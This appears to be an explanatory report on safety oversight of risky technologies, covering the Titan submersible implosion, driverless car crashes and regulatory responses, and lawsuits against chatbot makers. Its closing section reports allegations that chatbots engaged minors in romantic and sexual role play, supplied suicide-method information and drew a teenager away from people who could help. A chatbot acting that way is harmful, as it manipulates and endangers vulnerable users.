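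The manufacturer of the first viewport certified it to only 650 metres, where the pressure is about 16% of that at 4,000 metres. The manufacturer urged OceanGate to test the unusual shape further or buy a certified window. OceanGate did neither, but that window was not on the fatal dive. After it was dropped in 2019, a German firm supplied a replacement of standard shape. OceanGate asked the firm to deliver the replacement without certification papers. The Marine Board thinks the second window could probably withstand the pressure and is unlikely to have caused the implosion.

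Rush relied on a monitoring system to warn him if the hull was about to fail. Acoustic sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres, while strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. A display in the cabin showed green, yellow or red according to limits that Rush set himself, and no employee could explain how he had chosen them. OceanGate never tested a full-size hull to destruction, so it did not know how much warning the sensors would give. A Boeing engineer testified that a hull could buckle without any acoustic warning. Three of the eight acoustic sensors were probably not working in 2022 or 2023.

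### The first hull cracks

In April 2019 Rush took three people to 3,760 metres in the first version of Titan. One of them, an experienced submersible owner, heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush by email that part of the hull seemed to be breaking down. The director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic. The next month a pilot found a crack about four feet long.

OceanGate told customers it had cancelled that summer's expedition because its support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. It dismissed the director of engineering in July. After a chamber test in October, it cut the hull's rated depth to 3,000 metres, about 800 metres shallower than the wreck.

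OceanGate then built a second carbon-fibre hull and reused the titanium parts from the first. In a test chamber, the new hull withstood the pressure at the Titanic's depth, but its test dives at sea went no deeper than 170 metres. The company began taking paying passengers to the wreck in 2021.

### What the 2022 data showed

On 15 July 2022, at the end of Titan's 80th dive, people on board and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of noise and an abrupt shift in strain. The director of engineering at the time noticed the shift and told Rush, who decided that the hull had merely moved in its frame. Staff inspected the small part of the hull they could see and found nothing. When a contractor raised passengers' concerns about the bang, a director told her she lacked "an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early.

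A sound hull deforms in proportion to depth, so a graph of strain against depth should be a straight line. On the next three dives, the line curved at shallow depths for several points on the hull. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. When investigators plotted the same readings against depth, the damage was obvious, and they concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had separated.

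OceanGate left Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland car park through most of the winter, although the site's operator had offered a cover for $1,750. The director of engineering resigned early in 2023 and Rush did not replace him. That summer the company saved money by chartering a smaller ship, which towed Titan through the open Atlantic instead of carrying it on deck. On 18 June the hull failed at 3,346 metres, on the first dive of the season to approach the wreck.

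Rush probably underestimated the danger, since he boarded Titan himself. But he had already seen one hull crack after making loud noises, and several experienced people had warned him about the design. He kept selling dives without finding out what had caused the bang. The case that he was reckless is therefore strong, and much stronger than the case that Boeing was reckless before its first crash.

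### How OceanGate stayed outside the rules

US law requires a submersible that carries even one paying passenger to have a Coast Guard certificate. The agency limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet, roughly the depth that emergency scuba divers can reach, so OceanGate's plans were impossible under the normal rules.

A local Coast Guard office can designate a craft as an oceanographic research vessel, which exempts it from most inspections. Such a vessel may carry scientists but not paying passengers. OceanGate obtained this designation for its first submersible, Antipodes, in 2010. In 2012 the Miami office first refused a designation because customers were paying for pilot training on board, then allowed the company to carry only oceanography students. OceanGate then returned to the San Francisco office, which had approved it before. When that office also objected to paying guests,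 the company replied that the dives would support two charities.

OceanGate called its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists", and passed some of their payments through its charitable foundation. Some customers helped with maintenance or tracking, but others did no work. The Marine Board considered all of them legally passengers because they had paid for the trip.

OceanGate did not apply for a certificate or a research designation for Titan. It asked about registering the submersible in the Bahamas in 2019 but dropped the idea after learning that it would have to get it classed. In 2021 its lawyer told a US court that Titan was registered in the Bahamas, but it was not registered in any state or country.

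US law still applied because an American company owned the craft. In 2017, a Coast Guard reservist who worked for OceanGate told Rush that the planned dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush replied he would operate in international waters and would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard interfered.

Titan sailed from Canada, but no Canadian authority inspected it either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, published in June 2026, found that the transport department knew Titan was operating from St. John's but did not know it was unregistered. Other Canadian departments had dealt with OceanGate since 2019, but the transport department had no procedure for getting information from them.

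The main international safety treaty covers ships that carry more than 12 passengers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has published guidelines for passenger submersibles, but they bind only operators in countries that have written them into national law.

### Why the warnings failed

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan and on 18 January 2018 submitted a report listing 26 items that needed attention. He wanted the hull tested further before anyone dived in the submersible. Rush met him the next day, and OceanGate dismissed him four days later.

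In February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency that protects seamen from retaliation for reporting safety problems. An OSHA investigator emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but a forensic search later found that the message never reached its recipient. Lochridge did not contact the Coast Guard himself. OSHA had a backlog and never began its investigation. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of giving OSHA confidential information. Washington state then had no law against lawsuits meant to silence critics, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December because the legal fight had worn him out.

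OSHA's task was to decide whether OceanGate had punished Lochridge unfairly. Only the Coast Guard could have stopped the dives, and it did not hear about them because a single email was lost. An inspector who visited in 2018 would have found a company preparing to carry paying passengers without a certificate, although the hull Lochridge complained about was not the one that imploded. The Marine Board of Investigation thinks early action might have led OceanGate to follow the rules or give up the expeditions.

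In March 2018 more than 20 other submersible experts signed a letter warning Rush that his "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe and urging him to follow industry standards. The Marine Technology Society, a professional body to which many of them belonged, decided that its rules barred it from sending the letter. Rush received a draft anyway and called the chairman of the society's submersibles committee to complain. The experts had no power to inspect Titan or stop it from diving. The nuclear industry's own inspectors had similar trouble at Peach Bottom until the regulator shut the plant, but no regulator oversaw OceanGate.

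### What the three investigations concluded

The third official inquiry was the National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), published that October. The three investigations largely agree about the engineering:

| | Marine Board of Investigation | National Transportation Safety Board | Transportation Safety Board of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the hull failed | Layers separated after dive 80; the final failure began near the front, in the cylinder or a glued joint | Layers separated after dive 80; further damage after dive 82 led to buckling | Damage built up with each dive until the hull imploded |
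| Main criticism | Poor design and testing, and a culture that suppressed warnings | Inadequate engineering, so the hull's real strength was unknown | Untested material properties, and poor risk management |
| Main proposal for national law | Build and maintain US submersibles to a classification society's standards | Commission an expert study, then write rules based on it | Make the IMO guidelines binding on submersibles with a link to Canada |

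The Marine Board suspects that winter frost and rough towing made the damage worse. The National Transportation Safety Board says the origin of the damage after dive 82 is unknown, which is the safer conclusion because the monitoring system was switched off between dives. Both American reports list weak regulation as a contributing cause.

All three bodies want the IMO to make its guidelines mandatory. That alone might not stop another Titan, because international shipping rules depend mainly on the country where a vessel is registered, and Titan was not registered in any country. The Canadian proposal would deal with this by covering any submersible that works with a Canadian support ship. The Titanic lies outside Canada's exclusive economic zone, but both ships that supported Titan's dives there were under Canadian management, and the one used in 2023 was registered in Canada. The Marine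 Board's proposal would cover any submersible that an American company builds, owns or operates, if it carries anyone besides the owner.

The Marine Board also wants the Coast Guard to stop designating submersibles as research vessels and to reconsider the 150-foot limit, which prevents deep-diving operators from obtaining a certificate and so leaves passengers on deep dives without its protection. People in the industry told the board that the limit discouraged legitimate businesses and may have tempted companies like OceanGate to operate illegally.

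Few of these proposals have taken effect. OSHA now sends seamen's complaints to a Coast Guard mailbox that staff monitor continuously, and the two agencies have held joint training. The Marine Board listed no new safety rules for submersibles among the actions taken by August 2025. In April 2026 Canada's transport department issued a bulletin with requirements for passenger submersibles, including reports on planned dives, but the Canadian investigators pointed out that such bulletins cannot be enforced. The IMO guidelines were still voluntary in June 2026.

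### What the passengers agreed to

Every passenger had to sign a waiver that mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulator had certified the craft. A passenger who read it knew the dive was dangerous. But the waiver also said Titan had made nearly 90 dives, without explaining that more than half were in the first hull, which had been scrapped. The final hull had made 35. Customers usually signed after paying and travelling, and those on the last dive signed on the ship heading for the wreck. Anyone who cancelled within 180 days of departure lost the whole fee.

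American courts often enforce such a waiver against a claim of ordinary negligence in a dangerous pastime. In most states it does not protect a company that was grossly negligent or reckless, and a court may disregard a waiver that a customer was deceived into signing. A federal statute also forbids passenger ships to disclaim liability for negligence on voyages between US ports or between a US and a foreign port, but it probably does not apply here because Titan's voyages began and ended in Newfoundland. A waiver does not bind third parties, who have not signed it.

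Nargeolet's family sued for more than $50 million in August 2024, alleging gross negligence (Michigan Public, 2024). The defendants include OceanGate, Rush's estate and a former director of engineering (Cosmic Log, 2024). The family's lawyers told Denver7 that OceanGate had made Nargeolet a crew member and deliberately hidden the craft's flaws from him.

OceanGate's liability to Nargeolet's family could be greater if a court accepts that he really was crew. Federal law lets the families of seamen sue an employer for negligence, and the employer cannot use a contract to avoid that liability. OceanGate had its paying customers sign a "crew agreement" to support its claim that they were not passengers.

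The suit also claims that those on board suffered "terror and mental anguish". The Marine Board of Investigation concluded that they died instantly. Titan's last typed message, sent seconds earlier, reported a routine release of weights, and the Board found no distress call. The family cannot use the Board's report as evidence, because federal law bars such reports from civil suits.

Lawyers quoted in ABC News' *Explorer's family could have difficulty winning their lawsuit against Titan sub owner* doubted that Nargeolet's family would recover much, partly because he knew the risks and partly because OceanGate might have no money. The company probably cannot pay a judgment. It had asked employees to go without pay in 2023, Rush had lent it $1.85 million in its last year, and the submersible and its launch platform had a declared value of only about $4.2 million. It has since closed its operations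 permanently.

Rush's estate asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that the family had sued in the wrong place (Riley, 2025, *Stockton Rush Estate Seeks To Exit OceanGate Death Suit*). The parties were still exchanging evidence in June 2026 (Adlin, 2026, *OceanGate Claims Explorer's Estate Withholding Critical Docs*).

The Marine Board said that if Rush had survived, it would have recommended referring him to the Department of Justice for possible prosecution under the "seaman's manslaughter" statute. Under that law, a captain whose negligence causes a death can go to prison. Prosecutors would have decided whether to charge him, but charges seem likely given how much evidence the Board collected. The Board proposed no civil penalties against OceanGate because such penalties are meant to make a company comply in future, and OceanGate no longer operates. Rush had already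 risked his own life in Titan, so a greater threat of lawsuits or prison might not have made him more careful. An inspector with the power to keep Titan in port could have stopped the dives without having to persuade him.

### What it cost everyone else

The hull imploded at 10.47 a.m., but the support ship did not report Titan missing until 7.10 that evening. Eleven vessels and four aircraft then searched more than 12,000 square nautical miles, although the people aboard were already dead. Searchers lost one underwater robot by sending it far below its rated depth. Another robot found the wreckage on 22 June.

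US law does not allow the Coast Guard to charge for a rescue, so taxpayers paid for its part in the search. OceanGate had not arranged for a deep-diving robot to stand by, as Coast Guard guidance recommends doing. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a robot on standby would probably have helped searchers find the Titan sooner and saved public resources, although nobody could have been rescued. OceanGate would have paid for the robot, while much of the saving would have gone to the public, so the cost of the search was an externality.

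The Marine Board's proposals could also burden careful submersible operators. If the Coast Guard adopts them, owners of research submersibles will lose their exemption and need full inspections, even if they have never carried a tourist. Operators that already class their craft would have less to change and would no longer compete with companies that save money by avoiding classification.

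## Driverless cars: testing among people who did not agree to it

Driverless cars mostly endanger pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. The passengers on the Titan submersible signed a waiver, but nobody asks pedestrians for permission before testing a car on their street. Their protection depends largely on where they live, because countries and even American states have different requirements for letting a car drive itself.

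### Three ways to approve a car

The United States relies on self-certification for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes minimum standards for brakes, airbags and other equipment, and each manufacturer declares that its models meet them. Unlike Boeing, a carmaker needs no federal certificate. If a model on the road violates a standard or has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses.

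When companies began testing driverless cars in the 2010s, no federal standard covered the driving software, so manufacturers did not have to certify it. That left the states, which regulate how people use the roads, to decide whether to allow testing. California required permits, while Arizona's governor allowed testing by executive order in 2015 without asking companies to apply.

Europe requires type approval before a new model can be sold. The manufacturer submits the model to a national authority, and a testing organisation checks it against the rules. Once one EU country has approved the model, the others must accept it. A 2022 regulation extended the system to fully automated vehicles, at first for no more than 1,500 of each type a year. But type approval depends on the quality of its tests. European authorities approved millions of Volkswagen diesels whose software reduced pollution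 only during an emissions test.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a named company to take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The government may authorise a car only if it can drive itself legally, without a human watching, and at least as safely as "careful and competent" human drivers. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat commits no offence. Instead, the regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime. Under an earlier Act, the car's insurer compensates injured people first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims do not have to prove that the software was defective. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

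### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

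| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
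| 1.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated her as a new object and could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane.

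Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard or sudden braking, the software waited one second, without alerting the driver, while it checked that the hazard was real. It then braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether, not merely to reduce the force of impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact at a constant 7 metres per second squared, the most the software allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 17 mph.

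Uber included the delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. This was a real concern, since other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half. But the Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo had an interest in this result and the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

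That left Vasquez as the main safeguard. Her job was to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB found that if she had been watching the road, she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds, and could probably have avoided her or braked enough to lessen the impact.

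Uber had made such inattention more likely. Until late 2017 each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and people who watch a machine that rarely fails tend to stop paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it seldom checked the video from inside its cars. It had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

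The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgment. It recommended that NHTSA require safety reports from companies testing driverless cars, and that Arizona have experts review a company's plans before allowing tests.

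### Why the driver was prosecuted and Uber was not

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the decision on whether to charge the company to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023).

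The law probably made Vasquez much easier to prosecute than Uber. Arizona forbids people to watch video while driving, and her streaming records showed what her phone had been playing. No comparable rule specified how many operators Uber had to use or required its software to brake for someone outside a crosswalk. Many engineers and managers also shared in the decisions that made the car dangerous, and each was responsible for only part of the result.

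*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when such a system fails. Vasquez had several seconds to respond, so this criticism does not excuse her. It applies more strongly to Uber, which kept relying on its operators to pay constant attention after catching many of them on their phones. Uber was at least negligent, and there is a serious case that it was reckless.

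Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When Uber resumed in Pittsburgh that December, it limited its cars to 25 mph, put two people in each, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in 2020.

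### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a San Francisco company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), began charging for driverless rides in 2022. It needed permits from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission. In August 2023 the commission voted to let Cruise and its rival Waymo carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour, over the objections of the city's fire and transport officials.

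On 2 October 2023 a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the light, and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Early news reports blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its executives concentrated on showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. At 3.45 the next morning an engineer told colleagues that the Cruise car had moved with her beneath it. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company began to brief officials later that day. Cruise did not mention it in its meetings with NHTSA and the DMV. Staff said they had tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had interfered.

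Accounts of what Cruise disclosed conflict. The DMV said Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. A forensic review could not establish which video the DMV saw. Cruise employees said the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had declined an offer to watch the recording, but a CPUC staff member swore that Cruise had never offered it and had supplied it only on 19 October, in reply to a formal request. Cruise discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport departments. NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise's written reports to the agency, sent one day and ten days after the accident, omitted the dragging.

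Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead them (Cruise, 2024). The firm did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that its report also omitted GM's internal discussions. Ten months after publishing the findings, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). For Cruise's written report to NHTSA, at least, that admission outweighs the law firm's more charitable reading.

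The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to the broadcaster KQED, the agency called the cars unsafe and said Cruise had "misrepresented" safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The financial penalties were small:

| Who imposed or received it | Amount |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
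| NHTSA | $1.5 million |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 |
| Settlement with the injured woman, as reported | $8 million |

The commission imposed the maximum penalty on Cruise, $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reported that the commission also rejected calls for an independent investigation. Federal prosecutors agreed to drop their charge after three years if Cruise set up a compliance programme and reported on it annually. NHTSA required Cruise to report regularly on how many cars it was running, how far they drove and which traffic laws they broke.

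The three fines came to about $2.1 million, trivial for GM, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could not run its main service without them. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business (GM, 2024). California had no more expertise in driverless software than Arizona did, but it required a permit that it could withdraw within weeks.

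### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was using it in a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

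McGee settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode part of the system. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. CBT News gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which is 33% of a total of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

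Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages.

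The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business association, objected that the verdict would require carmakers to install safety features that are not standard in the industry. A Washington Legal Foundation lawyer argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing Tesla made no sense when the jury had held the driver primarily responsible. But a jury can find that a driver caused most of a crash and still find that the manufacturer knowingly left a serious danger in place. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

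The verdict covered decisions that self-certification had left to Tesla, such as where drivers could switch on Autopilot. But it came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had sold millions of cars in the meantime.

### Waymo and the freeway ban

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, became the main American robotaxi company after Cruise withdrew. By November 2026 it was providing more than half a million rides a week, and that month California restricted Waymo too.

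On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures. The company said that nobody had been hurt in the Highway 101 incident and that its cars had not hit anything.

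Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). This was its second such halt in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026), but its cars can still use city streets. By the end of November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on a single day, one of them for a problem it could not yet fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

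The DMV acted before anyone was injured. Cruise had kept its permits for three weeks after its car dragged a pedestrian, and Uber had not needed a permit in Arizona.

### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

A week after the ban, Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) described Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

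Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, explain the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They count the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divide by the miles its cars drove without a human at the wheel. For human drivers, they use police records and traffic estimates from the same counties. They adjust the human figures for minor injuries that nobody reports to the police, and because Waymo's cars spend more time on some streets than others. Suppose human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles on those streets. Over 270 million miles they would have 1,080, and a fleet with 82% fewer would have about 194.

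With so many crashes to count, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The choice of human drivers for comparison matters more, because the benchmark includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. Beating it does not show that Waymo's cars match a sober, attentive driver in a new car, a comparison closer to the British standard. The adjustment for unreported injuries is also an estimate. Outsiders can check the arithmetic because Waymo's crash reports are public, but they have to rely on companies to report fully, which Cruise failed to do.

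Deaths are much rarer than injuries and therefore harder to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show with 95% confidence that they killed fewer people than human drivers, who then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars had no fatal crashes at all, they would need

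ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, even if other drivers were mainly to blame. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, but a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have about a one-in-five chance of recording one death or none over that distance. The 82% figure therefore cannot be assumed to apply to deaths.

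Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared accidents involving several companies' automated cars with accidents involving human-driven cars in *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024). The automated cars were less likely to have an accident in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The data included older systems and cars with safety drivers, so the result is weak evidence about Waymo's current fleet, but it shows how a good average can hide particular weaknesses.

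In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and the law professor William Widen argue more broadly that a car is not acceptably safe just because it causes fewer crashes on average. It must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people such as pedestrians, or drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Waymo's record with pedestrians is encouraging, since Kusano and colleagues found 92% fewer injury crashes involving them. As for negligence, a human driver who repeatedly entered closed construction zones could lose their licence even if they never hit anyone.

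### Whether early deployment saves lives

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so delaying a safer kind of car could lead to many deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, found that allowing driverless cars on the road when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver would usually save more lives than waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In some scenarios, allowing them earlier saved hundreds of thousands more lives over several decades, partly because the cars improve through use.

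A similar argument might justify testing cars that are still worse than human drivers. Suppose test cars travel 100 million miles at ten times the human death rate, killing about ten more people than human drivers would over the same distance. Suppose also that the tests make mature driverless cars available a year sooner, and that those cars do a tenth of American driving at half the human death rate. The extra year would save about 2,000 lives.

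The calculation depends on the risky tests bringing the date forward, and on having no safer way to learn the same things. Uber's decisions fail the second condition, because it could have learned as much with two people in each car and Volvo's emergency braking working, at the cost of some engineering and more wages. Removing the second operator let it test more cars, but Herzberg's death then stopped its road tests for nine months. Cruise's handling of its accident helped end its service. Driverless cars may save lives, which is a reason to test them, but that does not justify omitting cheap precautions.

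One objection to testing driverless cars on public roads is that the people put at risk did not agree to it and may gain nothing from it. Herzberg had no home address and was an unlikely customer for a robotaxi, while Uber stood to profit. Drug trials normally need the participants' consent, however many future patients might benefit. By that standard, testing an experimental car on a public street makes passers-by participants in a trial without their consent.

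Defenders reply that pedestrians do not consent to human drivers either, including newly licensed teenagers. Most people accept that risk because they also drive or travel by car, and so impose similar risks on others. The reply is strong when a driverless car is already safer than the driver it replaces, since pedestrians then have little reason to refuse. It is weak when the car is still more dangerous than an ordinary driver, as Uber's software probably was without an attentive operator, because pedestrians then face extra risk so that a company can develop a product and other people can benefit later.

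Nobody could ask every pedestrian in a city for permission, and letting each of them veto a test would end testing. A public authority can decide on their behalf, but it needs evidence from the company and the power to refuse. It can also require precautions, and insurance that pays victims without a long dispute over fault. San Francisco's residents had some of this protection in 2023, although their city's objections did not prevail. In Tempe, nobody had reviewed Uber's plans on behalf of the people who would be crossing the road.

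## Chatbots: released first, judged in court later

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can converse about almost anything, in November 2022. American law did not require such a product to be approved before sale, and no official standard described how a safe chatbot should behave. OpenAI and its competitors tested their own models, sometimes with invited outsiders, and decided when to release them. Bereaved families later sued, and their lawsuits became the first outside examination of chatbot safety that the companies could not refuse, because a court can order a defendant to hand over internal documents.

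### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The first major suit concerned Character.AI, an app on which people chat with fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and some employees warned that users might read too much meaning into a machine's words. They left that November, founded Character Technologies and launched their own chatbot about a year later, so Google's refusal delayed the technology's release only briefly. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model, and rehired both founders.

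Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages twelve and over. He became attached to chatbots playing characters from *Game of Thrones*, which told him they loved him and engaged in sexual role play. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after messaging one of the chatbots.

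His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case. At that stage, before anyone has examined the evidence, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a claim. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, including those against Google, which had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

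Character Technologies and Google settled in January 2026 on confidential terms. The free-speech group FIRE explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. As a result, no higher court reviewed Judge Conway's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT about suicide for months. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents claim strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods and drew him away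 from people who could have helped. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued without anyone intervening.

The Raines say OpenAI rushed out its chatbot for commercial reasons, knowing that a product that remembered users, showed empathy and tended to agree with them would endanger vulnerable people. After the launch, according to the Raines, the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion, as Godoy (2025) reported in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*. If the evidence supports their account, OpenAI was reckless.

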